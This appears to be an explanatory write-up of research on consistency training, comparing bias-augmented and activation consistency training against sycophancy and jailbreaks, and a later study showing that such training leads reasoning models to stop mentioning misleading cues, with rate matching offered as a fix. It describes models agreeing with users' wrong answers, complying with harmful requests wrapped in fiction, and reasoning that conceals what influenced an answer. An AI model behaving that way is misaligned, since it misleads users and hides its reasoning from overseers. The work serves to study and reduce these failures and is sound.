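Some changes to a prompt add information that should not affect the answer. A user may mention which answer they prefer, and a sycophantic model then agrees even if that answer is wrong. A jailbreak places a harmful request inside other text, such as a fictional scenario, so that the model complies when it would otherwise refuse.

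Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of making models ignore such additions. The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues:

1. The model answers a clean prompt, without the irrelevant text.
2. The developer adds the irrelevant text to the prompt.
3. Training raises the probability of the recorded answer given the altered prompt.

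The second, activation consistency training (ACT), compares hidden states instead of answers. It penalises the squared distance between the hidden states for the altered prompt and those the original model produced for the clean one. The penalty covers every layer. It applies only to the final tokens that the two prompts share, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

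Both methods use a fixed target from the original model, so only the response to the altered prompt has to change. PPCL instead allows the predictions for both wordings to move, so the model can reduce the penalty by making its good answer worse. The fixed-target methods still depend on a good response to the clean prompt, and they don't teach the model to behave better than it already does.

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching the hidden states would work. They copied the clean prompt's hidden states into the model while it processed a prompt that suggested a wrong answer. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

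They trained four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured helpfulness by accuracy on ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. BCT reduced sycophancy in every model without lowering MMLU accuracy, and raised accuracy by about two standard errors in the two 27-billion-parameter models. ACT reduced sycophancy about as well. Training on answers from an older model gave lower MMLU accuracy than BCT and reduced sycophancy no more than BCT did, which supports using the model's own current answers.

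BCT worked better than ACT against jailbreaks. ACT had almost no effect on how often the models refused harmless requests.

### Consistent answers that conceal an influence

Training a model to reproduce its response to a clean prompt after text has been added to that prompt also teaches it not to mention the added text. This matters for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because people may rely on that reasoning to notice what influenced the answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B. They trained each model to resist one kind of misleading cue in multiple-choice questions, then tested it on that kind and five others.

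BCT greatly reduced the influence of the trained cue on both models. Across the five new cues, it reduced the average influence on Llama but not on GPT OSS, mainly because GPT OSS became more susceptible to one of them. When a cue still changed an answer to the suggested one, both models mentioned the cue much less often than before BCT.

Some of this fall may come from how Imran and colleagues selected the questions. The questions were very difficult, and they sampled only one answer with the cue and one without, so some changes towards the suggested answer were probably guesses unrelated to the cue. If training removes many of the changes the cue caused, guesses make up a larger share of the remaining changes, and mentions of the cue become rarer even without concealment.

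Their alternative, rate matching, trains the model to choose the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue, and places no direct constraint on its reasoning. If p is the rate with the cue and q the rate without it, each response to the prompt with the cue receives the reward

−(p − q)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it does not. With p = 0.40 and q = 0.05, a response that follows the cue receives −0.21 and any other response receives 0.14. Reinforcement learning therefore lowers p, and the reward disappears once the two rates are equal.

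Rate matching reduced the influence of the trained cue less than BCT did. On the new cues, it matched BCT's reduction on Llama and reduced the average influence on GPT OSS, which BCT had not done. It did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue on either model, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain BCT's results. However, GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often after rate matching, so leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

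The method needs few questions but a lot of computation. Imran and colleagues trained on 64 questions and sampled 128 responses to each of the two versions of every question, or 16,384 in total. For BCT, they used 2,048 questions and the same number of ordinary instructions, with one recorded response for each.
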